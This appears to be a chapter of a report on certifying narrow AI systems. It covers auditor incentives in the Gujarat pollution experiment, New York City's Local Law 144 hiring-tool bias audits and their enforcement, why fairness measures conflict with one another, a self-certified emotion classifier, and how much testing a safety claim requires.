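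Selecting favourable data is an easier method. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most attractive numbers. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a scientist repeats an analysis until the result is statistically significant. The terms "safety-washing" and "fairwashing" suggest deliberate deception, which is hard to prove. But the maker who chose the cheaper assessor deceived nobody, and buyers still got a less informative certificate.

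### The Gujarat experiment

The best reply to the sceptics comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Since 1996, plants have hired and paid auditors to visit in three seasons, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. By some accounts, a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

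Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new arrangement, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
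- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a check.
- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of these plants, which made it possible to compare true and reported pollution under both arrangements.

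Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people, because auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one.

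Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary) in the group with the new arrangement. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports.

This is strong evidence that the way the market worked caused the false reports, and that outside assessment does not inevitably produce them. It is less clear which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

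Another team could repeat the Gujarat auditors' measurements, just as it could check the scores from a hiring classifier with fixed weights. But Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Without the limit, an honest reading would have had no clear consequence for the plant. And if the limit had been too high to protect people's health, honest auditors would have certified harmful plants. The experiment therefore answers the sceptics' objection that firms can earn a mark without following the required practice, but not their objection that firms can follow the practice without achieving its goal.

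### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most direct test of these arguments on narrow AI. The law, which the city council passed in 2021 and which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that score or select people for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool. The audit isn't strictly certification, because the auditor doesn't have to declare that the tool meets any requirement. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can present the published summary as a sign of approval.

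The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get its impact ratio. The law requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It doesn't require them for age or disability, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

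Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so no audit result counts as a failure. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, though it might be breaking others. The city's rules also leave much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

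The required figures can also miss bias. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of Holistic AI, which sells these audits, criticise the use of the median. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score, 50, but the second group's scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 14 rather than 6. Half of each group scores above 50, so both impact ratios are 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 60, it interviews about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second, a ratio of about 0.2.

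The same thing happened with real data. A recruitment company that used a score of 50 as its cut-off gave Filippi and colleagues ten scoring models and the scores of 77,460 candidates. They checked each model for bias by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four, whether a group was below 0.8 depended on whether they used the median or the company's cut-off. In three of those four, the bias appeared only with the company's cut-off.

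The audit also doesn't check whether the tool can recognise a suitable applicant. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who also sell audits, note in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that the auditor can compute an impact ratio without knowing who was qualified. A program that scored people at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample.

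### Employers that decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Coverage therefore depends more on how the employer uses the tool than on the software. Two employers could use the same classifier, and only the one whose managers give it the most weight would need an audit. In *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the law firm Fisher Phillips explains that an employer can properly consider itself exempt if human managers play the main role, and describes state bills that would close this gap.

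The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. They found that software vendors had asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups wanted to remove the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt, but the words stayed.

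Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers had complied. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools were exempt. An employer might also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or published it where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped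 using these tools for jobs in New York to comply.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. But a larger search had a similar result. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications. Much of that software may be exempt, which again makes it impossible to calculate a rate of non-compliance.

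### How auditors describe the work

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which is always awful but necessary for the later ones.

Sceptics would expect auditors to please their clients, and the interviews partly support this. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew. Some also advised the companies they audited and saw no conflict with their independence. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they thought auditors shouldn't give advice, and they found it more profitable to help companies prepare. Some employers had used one of their own departments for an audit that was supposed to be independent.

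Getting data was a more immediate problem. The law places duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools usually have the data. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. Auditors also guessed applicants' race from their names, which the city's rules prohibit.

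Auditors could easily have cherry-picked data. One said that someone acting in bad faith could choose "rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. The interviews show that the rules left the choice of data largely to people with a commercial interest in the result, though they can't establish how many auditors cherry-picked.

The interviews also give some support for audits. Several auditors said the law had led clients to examine how they used AI, sometimes for the first time. One recalled a client who first denied a bias, then despaired, and finally accepted it.

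### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits. Their 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection.

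Employers may also have kept their worst results private. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help rejected applicants sue. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, but Wright and colleagues note that a federal discrimination case could cost much more. They conclude that the published ratios may make the tools look fairer than they are.

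Even the published figures are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. If it also rejected 20 people whose sex was not recorded, and all were women, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each audit that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. They consider this case unlikely. If people with missing data are spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure is 28%.

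Some audits revealed little about how the tool worked in practice. If an employer lacks enough data of its own, the auditor may combine data from several employers or use test data. Reports often didn't make clear whether the data included any of the employer's own applicants. In some cases, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make almost any tool look fair.

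The auditors didn't apply the law's formula consistently. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1.

Auditors and vendors still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit didn't say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, in some cases without demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

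### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of this enforcement covering the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

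Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers published the results. An operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so their company stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

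The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department checked only employers that had published an audit. It would have missed any employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. This defence is weak because most test complaints were misrouted.

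The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints, consult the city's technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

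In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described stricter enforcement as a possibility that could arrive quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's but leaves out the bias audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses, and a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, an employer in Illinois violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

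### Audits, scope and enforcement

Local Law 144, which newspapers have called a failure, has faults in its audits, its scope and its enforcement. Sceptics could cite the law as proof that auditing narrow AI doesn't work, but the faults in scope and enforcement are separate from those in the audits. Imagining that the city enforced the present law perfectly is one way to distinguish them.

| Finding | Where the fault lies | Would perfect enforcement solve it? |
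|---|---|---|
| The city found one violation where the Comptroller found 17 potential ones | Enforcement | Yes |
| Clients paid for audits and didn't publish them | Enforcement, and the risk of lawsuits | Yes, if the law covered their tools |
| Only 18 of 391 employers had published an audit | Mostly unknown, but partly scope | Only for employers that the law covers |
| Audits used pooled or random data | Rules for audits | Only where the auditor broke the rules |
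| The median concealed a bias at the real cut-off | Rules for audits | No |
| No impact ratio counts as a failure | Rules for audits | No |

The low number of published audits is poor evidence against auditing, since most employers may have had no duty to commission one. The contents of the audits are better evidence. An employer could follow every rule and publish a summary based on other companies' applicants, from which a job-seeker would not learn whether the employer's own classifier is biased. The law's own rules therefore allowed the second failure that Cihon and colleagues describe, in which a company adopts the practice without achieving its goal.

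The evidence on dishonest auditors is thinner. In Gujarat, engineers returned to the same plants and measured again. The New York studies relied on published documents, interviews, surveys and test calls. None of them retested an audited tool, so they don't show what share of the published ratios is false, and there is no New York figure to compare with Gujarat's 29%. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want regulators to re-examine a small sample of audited systems in depth, which would begin to provide such a figure.

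The evidence from Gujarat also suggests that if New York simply made 0.8 a pass mark, while employers still chose their auditors and the auditors still chose the data, many audits would report ratios just above it. Gujarat's auditors had a firm limit, and while the plants were paying them, many reported readings just below it. New York currently has no pass mark, so an employer with a bad result has more reason to hide the audit than to falsify it.

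## Whether fairness can be certified

If New York adopted a pass mark for its bias audits, it would first have to choose a measure of fairness. The impact ratio is one of many, and a classifier that scores well on one measure can score badly on another.

Suppose the hiring classifier scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Recruiters consider 500 applicants suitable in group A and 200 in group B, so the base rates (the share of suitable applicants) are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the classifier forwards 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

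| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants forwarded | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants forwarded | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
| All applicants forwarded | 500 | 320 |
| Share of forwarded applicants who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The seller can truthfully say that suitable applicants are equally likely to be forwarded whichever group they belong to, and that the same is true of unsuitable applicants. This property is called error rate balance. But 80% of the applicants forwarded from group A are suitable, compared with 50% of those from group B, so the classifier fails the test called predictive parity. It also forwards 50% of group A and 32% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of 32 / 50, or 0.64, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

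### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from the arithmetic of the confusion matrix. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR the true-positive rate, or sensitivity, and FPR the false-positive rate, which is the share of unsuitable applicants forwarded. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of forwarded applicants who are suitable. For every person in the group, the program forwards TPR × *p* suitable applicants and FPR × (1 − *p*) unsuitable ones. The ratio of unsuitable to suitable applicants among those forwarded is therefore:

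FPR × (1 − *p*) / (TPR × *p*) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain such conflicts:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ, unless the program forwards no unsuitable applicants. Suppose the seller wants 80% of the forwarded applicants from group B to be suitable, as in group A, and still to forward 80% of the suitable ones. The FPR for group B then has to fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. An unsuitable applicant from group A would be four times as likely to be forwarded as one from group B. The program would also forward only 200 people from group B, which would lower the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.4.

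Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equal PPVs, the identity implies that the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones even if COMPAS rated the same share of reoffenders high-risk in both groups. It rated a larger share of black reoffenders high-risk, which widened the gap further.

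*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that a score can be read as a probability, so 70% of the applicants in each group who score 0.7 are suitable. The second is that suitable applicants have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unsuitable applicants do too. A program can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

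Let *y* be the average score of suitable applicants and *x* that of unsuitable ones, with both averages the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. In group A, where *p* is 0.5, this gives *x* = 1 − *y*. In group B, where *p* is 0.2, it gives *x* = (1 − *y*) / 4. Both equations hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the program makes no mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Their theorem applies to human decision-makers too, so an employer can't avoid it by going back to recruiters.

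There are partial ways around these results. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed under what conditions a program can have calibrated scores and still produce yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. A certification scheme could require both properties. The employer would still find fewer suitable people among the forwarded applicants from group B, because Chouldechova's identity applies to the decisions however the program makes them.

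### The price of a smaller gap

A certifier might accept that perfect fairness is impossible and set a limit on each gap instead. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, worked out what this costs. For yes-or-no decisions, their result is:

gap in selection rates + gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

The gap in error rates here is the difference between the groups' TPRs or between their FPRs, whichever is larger. The last term, TPR − FPR, indicates how well the program tells suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. For the hiring classifier, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the left-hand side is also 0.18, all of it from the gap in selection rates. With these base rates, no program that distinguishes applicants this well can have a smaller total gap.

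If a scheme allowed a total of only 0.09, the seller would have to accept a program half as informative. The seller could comply by rejecting a random half of all applicants before looking at their scores. The program would then forward 25% of group A and 16% of group B. This would halve the gap but help nobody, and the impact ratio would still be 0.64.

According to the paper's main theorem, if two groups differ at all in the data a program receives, then however many fairness criteria the program meets, there is another that it violates. Smola and Smola conclude that no finite checklist can certify fairness. But a "criterion" here can compare the groups' averages on almost any function of the data, so the one a program violates might be something no applicant would care about. In their experiment with the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two best criteria was too small to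 measure. The theorem also doesn't cover fairness between individuals or definitions based on cause and effect. It does rule out certifying a program as "fair" without qualification, but not certifying a specific property, such as equal true-positive rates for men and women, within three percentage points.

### Choosing a measure

A scheme therefore has to choose a measure and defend it, and the best measure depends on the product. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so a mammography program that recalled equal shares of women in their forties and their sixties would either miss cancers in the older group or alarm many healthy younger women. A scheme for that product has good reason to ignore selection rates and instead compare how many cancers the program misses in each group.

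Hiring is a harder case because each fairness measure serves different people. Equal true-positive rates protect suitable applicants, who can reasonably demand the same chance whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity mainly serves the employer, who wants forwarded applicants to be equally likely to be suitable in every group. Equal selection rates matter most to people who think the base rates are themselves the result of unfairness. If local firms trained only men as welders for thirty years, few women will be suitable for a welding job today, and a program with equal error rates will select a smaller share of women than of men. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and hard to justify for predicting reoffending. I expect many employers to disagree about employment, and calculation can't settle that disagreement.

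The scheme's operators can at least state whose interests they put first. If they let the seller choose the fairness measure, the seller can calculate all of them and advertise the one with the best result. The hiring classifier's seller would advertise its error rates, and COMPAS's seller would advertise its predictive parity.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule has been American employers' default measure of fairness since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule is easy to calculate, but its limits matter more when a certifier uses it as a pass mark.

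A high impact ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates. An employer that accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, though it rejects people from the second group five times as often. An employer can also meet the rule without helping anyone. If the hiring classifier randomly rejected 100 of the 500 applicants it now forwards from group A, it would forward 40% of that group, and the ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.8. Eighty suitable people would lose their chance of an interview, and nobody in group B would gain one.

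A group ratio also can't show whether the program treated a particular rejected applicant unfairly. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking decisions one at a time. His tool replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and features that closely track them (proxies), with those of the favoured group, then scores the application again. If the decision changes, the tool flags it for a person to review. On a standard dataset of American incomes, reviewing 5% of decisions in the order the tool suggested found 55% of the people harmed in this sense, compared with 6% when the order was based on group membership. The test is partly circular, because Barach defines harm by the same substitution that the tool performs. The tool also misses any proxy that nobody has listed, and correcting the flagged decisions didn't bring the impact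 ratio up to 0.8. But checking individual decisions gives an applicant something to contest, which a group average does not.

The guidelines let an employer with a ratio below 0.8 keep a test by showing that it was valid for the job. A selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination "unless justified" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says the central question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. A certifier who adopts the ratio but drops the question about validity leaves out the more informative half of the method.

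The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In an opinion dated 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The EEOC plans to rescind the parts that interpret the law and, according to the National Law Review, projected in its agenda a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. New York's audits would still report impact ratios, because the city's law requires them, but a certifier that uses 0.8 could no longer justify the figure just by citing federal practice.

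### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is one of the more detailed guides to assessing an AI product. It covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first rates the possible harm in each area as low, medium or high, then examines in detail only the areas rated medium or high.

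For fairness, the maker has to document which groups the product might put at a disadvantage and which kinds of unequal treatment are acceptable in its setting. The maker must then name a formal definition of fairness and a way to measure it. An appendix lists nearly twenty definitions, including all the measures in the hiring example. If the maker chooses definitions that conflict, the documentation must cover how the maker deals with the conflict. Finally, the maker has to set and justify a target interval for each measure and report test results against those targets.

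This is a sensible response to the impossibility results because it makes somebody choose a measure and give reasons. But the catalogue sets no numerical thresholds, leaving people to decide case by case which criteria and thresholds are appropriate. In practice, the maker or its consultant writes the documentation, so the maker proposes the targets for its own product. An outside assessor can reject a poor justification but has no agreed threshold to apply instead.

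### An emotion classifier that passed

Three researchers in Graz have twice tried the catalogue on a real product. RIOT is an art installation in which a visitor watches a film about a riot. A webcam photographs the visitor's face, a classifier labels it as angry, afraid, calm or surprised, and the label determines how the film continues.

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed the original system from its documentation. They judged that its reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that its fairness was "not certifiable" because the developers had defined no measure of fairness and no groups to compare. This could not be fixed because nobody maintained the software any more.

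In their next attempt, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the classifier and then improved it, using the catalogue as a guide. They covered only reliability and fairness. The rebuilt original labelled 53.88% of its validation images correctly, and the improved version labelled 68.19% of its test images correctly, above their minimum of 60%.

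| Group | Accuracy of the improved classifier |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.78% |
| Men | 66.22% |
| White people | nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| African-American people | 62% |
| People under 70 | more than 68% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.61% |

They accepted gaps of 3.56 percentage points between women and men and up to 7.85 points between racial groups. They set aside the result for people over 70 because they could find no further training images and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the classifier met the catalogue's requirements in both areas.

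The exercise improved the product in ways that a review of paperwork would not have. The original training images had no information on age, sex or race, and when the team added it, they found that white faces dominated. They then collected more images and simulated headscarves, caps and poor lighting. Accuracy stayed above 66% in all of these tests except the one with blurred images, where it was about 55%. The team also published the code and the poor result for older people, which a seller might have left out. They concluded that the catalogue is useful while developing a product, but that passing it doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act.

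The improvement in accuracy is probably smaller than the gap between the two headline figures, since they come from different sets of images. The team added a third collection of photographs for the improved version and halved the number of calm faces, so the later test may have been easier or harder.

### Who set the limits

Autischer and colleagues give no reason for the 60% minimum or for accepting a gap of 7.85 points. Random guessing among four emotions would be right about 25% of the time, so 60% is well above chance. It may be enough for an art installation, where mistaking fear for surprise means the visitor sees a different scene. But the classifier would have failed if the minimum had been 70%, and it would have failed on race if the maximum gap had been five points.

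The same three people built the improved classifier, set the limits, ran the tests and judged the results. They acknowledge that this is self-certification and that an independent assessment would add to it. I see no sign that they bent the limits to get a pass, but a reader couldn't tell if another team certifying its own system had done so. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) describes the wider problem that approximate fairness depends on empirically chosen thresholds for acceptable unfairness. It mentions an alternative that requires a program to be at most a stated fraction as unfair as a version built without regard to fairness. Such a limit is easier to interpret, though somebody still has to choose the fraction.

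The decision about people over 70 is more troubling. The classifier scored 45.61% for them, more than 14 points below its own minimum, yet the final assessment says that demographic gaps were acceptable in all the categories tested. The number of older faces may have been small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a shortfall of that size needed a better justification than the installation's target audience. People over 70 may visit the gallery too, so if the installation isn't meant for them, the certificate and a sign in the gallery should say so.

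A maker who sets both the operating domain and the groups to be compared can respond to any failure by excluding the cases where it occurs. If the hiring classifier's seller found that it did badly with applicants over 55, the seller could declare it intended for early-career jobs. That might be honest, or it might be a way to sell a product that discriminates by age with a fairness certificate attached. Autischer and colleagues do warn that the problem with older people would need to be resolved before the system could be certified for other uses.

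Their choice of measure also makes the product look fairer. They compared overall accuracy, one of the definitions the catalogue permits. By that measure, the hiring classifier at the start of this section would look perfectly fair, because it makes the correct decision for 800 of the 1,000 people in each group. Equal accuracy can also hide different kinds of mistakes. If the emotion classifier mistook calm black men for angry ones and angry white men for calm ones equally often, its accuracy would be the same for both groups.

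The group labels are also uncertain, because the team used another classifier, FairFace, to estimate people's age and race from their photographs instead of asking them. Random errors in such labels make gaps between groups look smaller. For example, if two groups were the same size and FairFace put a tenth of each in the other, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

### Confidence is not reliability

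The reliability assessment relied partly on the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the emotion it chooses. Autischer and colleagues found the original classifier's confidence alarmingly low, at about 27%, and report an increase to 78.7% as a substantial improvement.

Whether higher confidence is better depends on how often the program is right. A well-calibrated program that is 27% confident on average is right 27% of the time. The original program gave all four emotions almost equal probabilities, with an average of 27% for its top choice. That choice was right about 54% of the time, so the program was badly underconfident.

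The improved version, by contrast, is overconfident by about 10.5 points if its average confidence is 78.7% and it is right 68.19% of the time. That is a real improvement in calibration over the original, but it isn't the improvement the team claims credit for. Any developer can make a classifier like this more confident by stretching its probabilities towards 0 and 1, without changing a single answer, and a scheme that rewarded confidence would encourage developers to do so.

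This diagnosis could change depending on which images the team used to measure confidence, which the paper doesn't report. The classifier was right on 78.75% of its training images, almost the same as the confidence figure. If the team measured confidence on those images, the match is little evidence that confidence would match accuracy on new faces. A proper check would group the test images by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The answer hardly matters for the installation, but a doctor who sees "79% certain" from a program that reads mammograms may decide against a second look. A certifier should therefore ask for that comparison rather than a high average confidence.

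### Measuring the wrong thing

Even if the team closed every gap, calibrated the scores and raised accuracy to 95%, the certificate could still be wrong about what the program measures. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. For example, a bathroom scale can be accurate to the gram for men and women alike and still be a poor test of health.

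*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 AI ethics measures from 257 papers. Nearly half measured fairness, and 87.5% of those looked at the model or its output. Few measures came with guidance on what value should lead anyone to change a product. The paper also cites earlier work showing that, in common fairness metrics, the concept of fairness is confused with the formula used to measure it.

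Emotion recognition is an extreme case because psychologists disagree about whether faces reliably reveal emotions. On the traditional view, associated with Paul Ekman, a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions that people everywhere recognise. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions varied considerably between cultures, situations and people in the same situation. The same expression could also accompany several emotions, or none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

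The labels on the photographs used to train such classifiers generally come from people who looked at a picture and named an emotion, or who asked somebody to pose one. An accuracy of 68.19% therefore means that the program agreed with those labels about two-thirds of the time, not that it correctly identified what 68% of the people felt. For RIOT, agreement with the labels may be good enough, since the artist wants the film to respond to a face and visitors can enjoy posing expressions. An employer who used the same program to find out whether candidates were nervous would need it to identify what they felt, and closing the accuracy gap between men and women would only spread the misreadings more evenly. A more accurate certificate would say "tested for agreement with human labels of facial expressions".

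The COMPAS classifier is supposed to predict crime, but researchers can usually check only whether the police arrest someone again. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher rearrest rate for the same behaviour.

In the hiring example, "suitable" meant judged suitable by recruiters. Suppose the recruiters wrongly rejected 100 people in group B because of unfamiliar schools or foreign job titles. The group then has 300 suitable applicants instead of 200. If the classifier forwarded those 100 people at the same rate as others the recruiters had rejected, it forwarded 20 of them. That means it found 180 of the 300 suitable applicants in group B, or 60%, compared with 80% in group A. With the same program and the same scores, the classifier now fails the only one of the three tests it had passed.

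An assessor who had only the recruiters' labels would never discover this. Adjusting the data doesn't necessarily help either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until both groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In these studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in a detail such as the applicant's name.

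An assessor could run a similar test on the classifier itself by submitting the same CV under two names and comparing the scores. This would catch a program that penalises a name, without relying on the recruiters' opinions. It would not show whether people with high scores can do the job. To find that out, somebody has to compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work, ideally including a few applicants the program would have rejected.

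## How much testing a safety claim needs

Even an assessor who measures the right thing can test only a sample of the cases a program will handle. If the program passes every test in the sample, the assessor can put an upper limit on its failure rate but can't conclude that it never fails.

Suppose a program fails on each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, a value of *p* that would have made such a run very unlikely is hard to believe. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

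(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| At most 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
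| At most 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A system would have to run for three billion hours without failing before testing alone could support a claim that it meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. That would take about 342,000 years on one machine.

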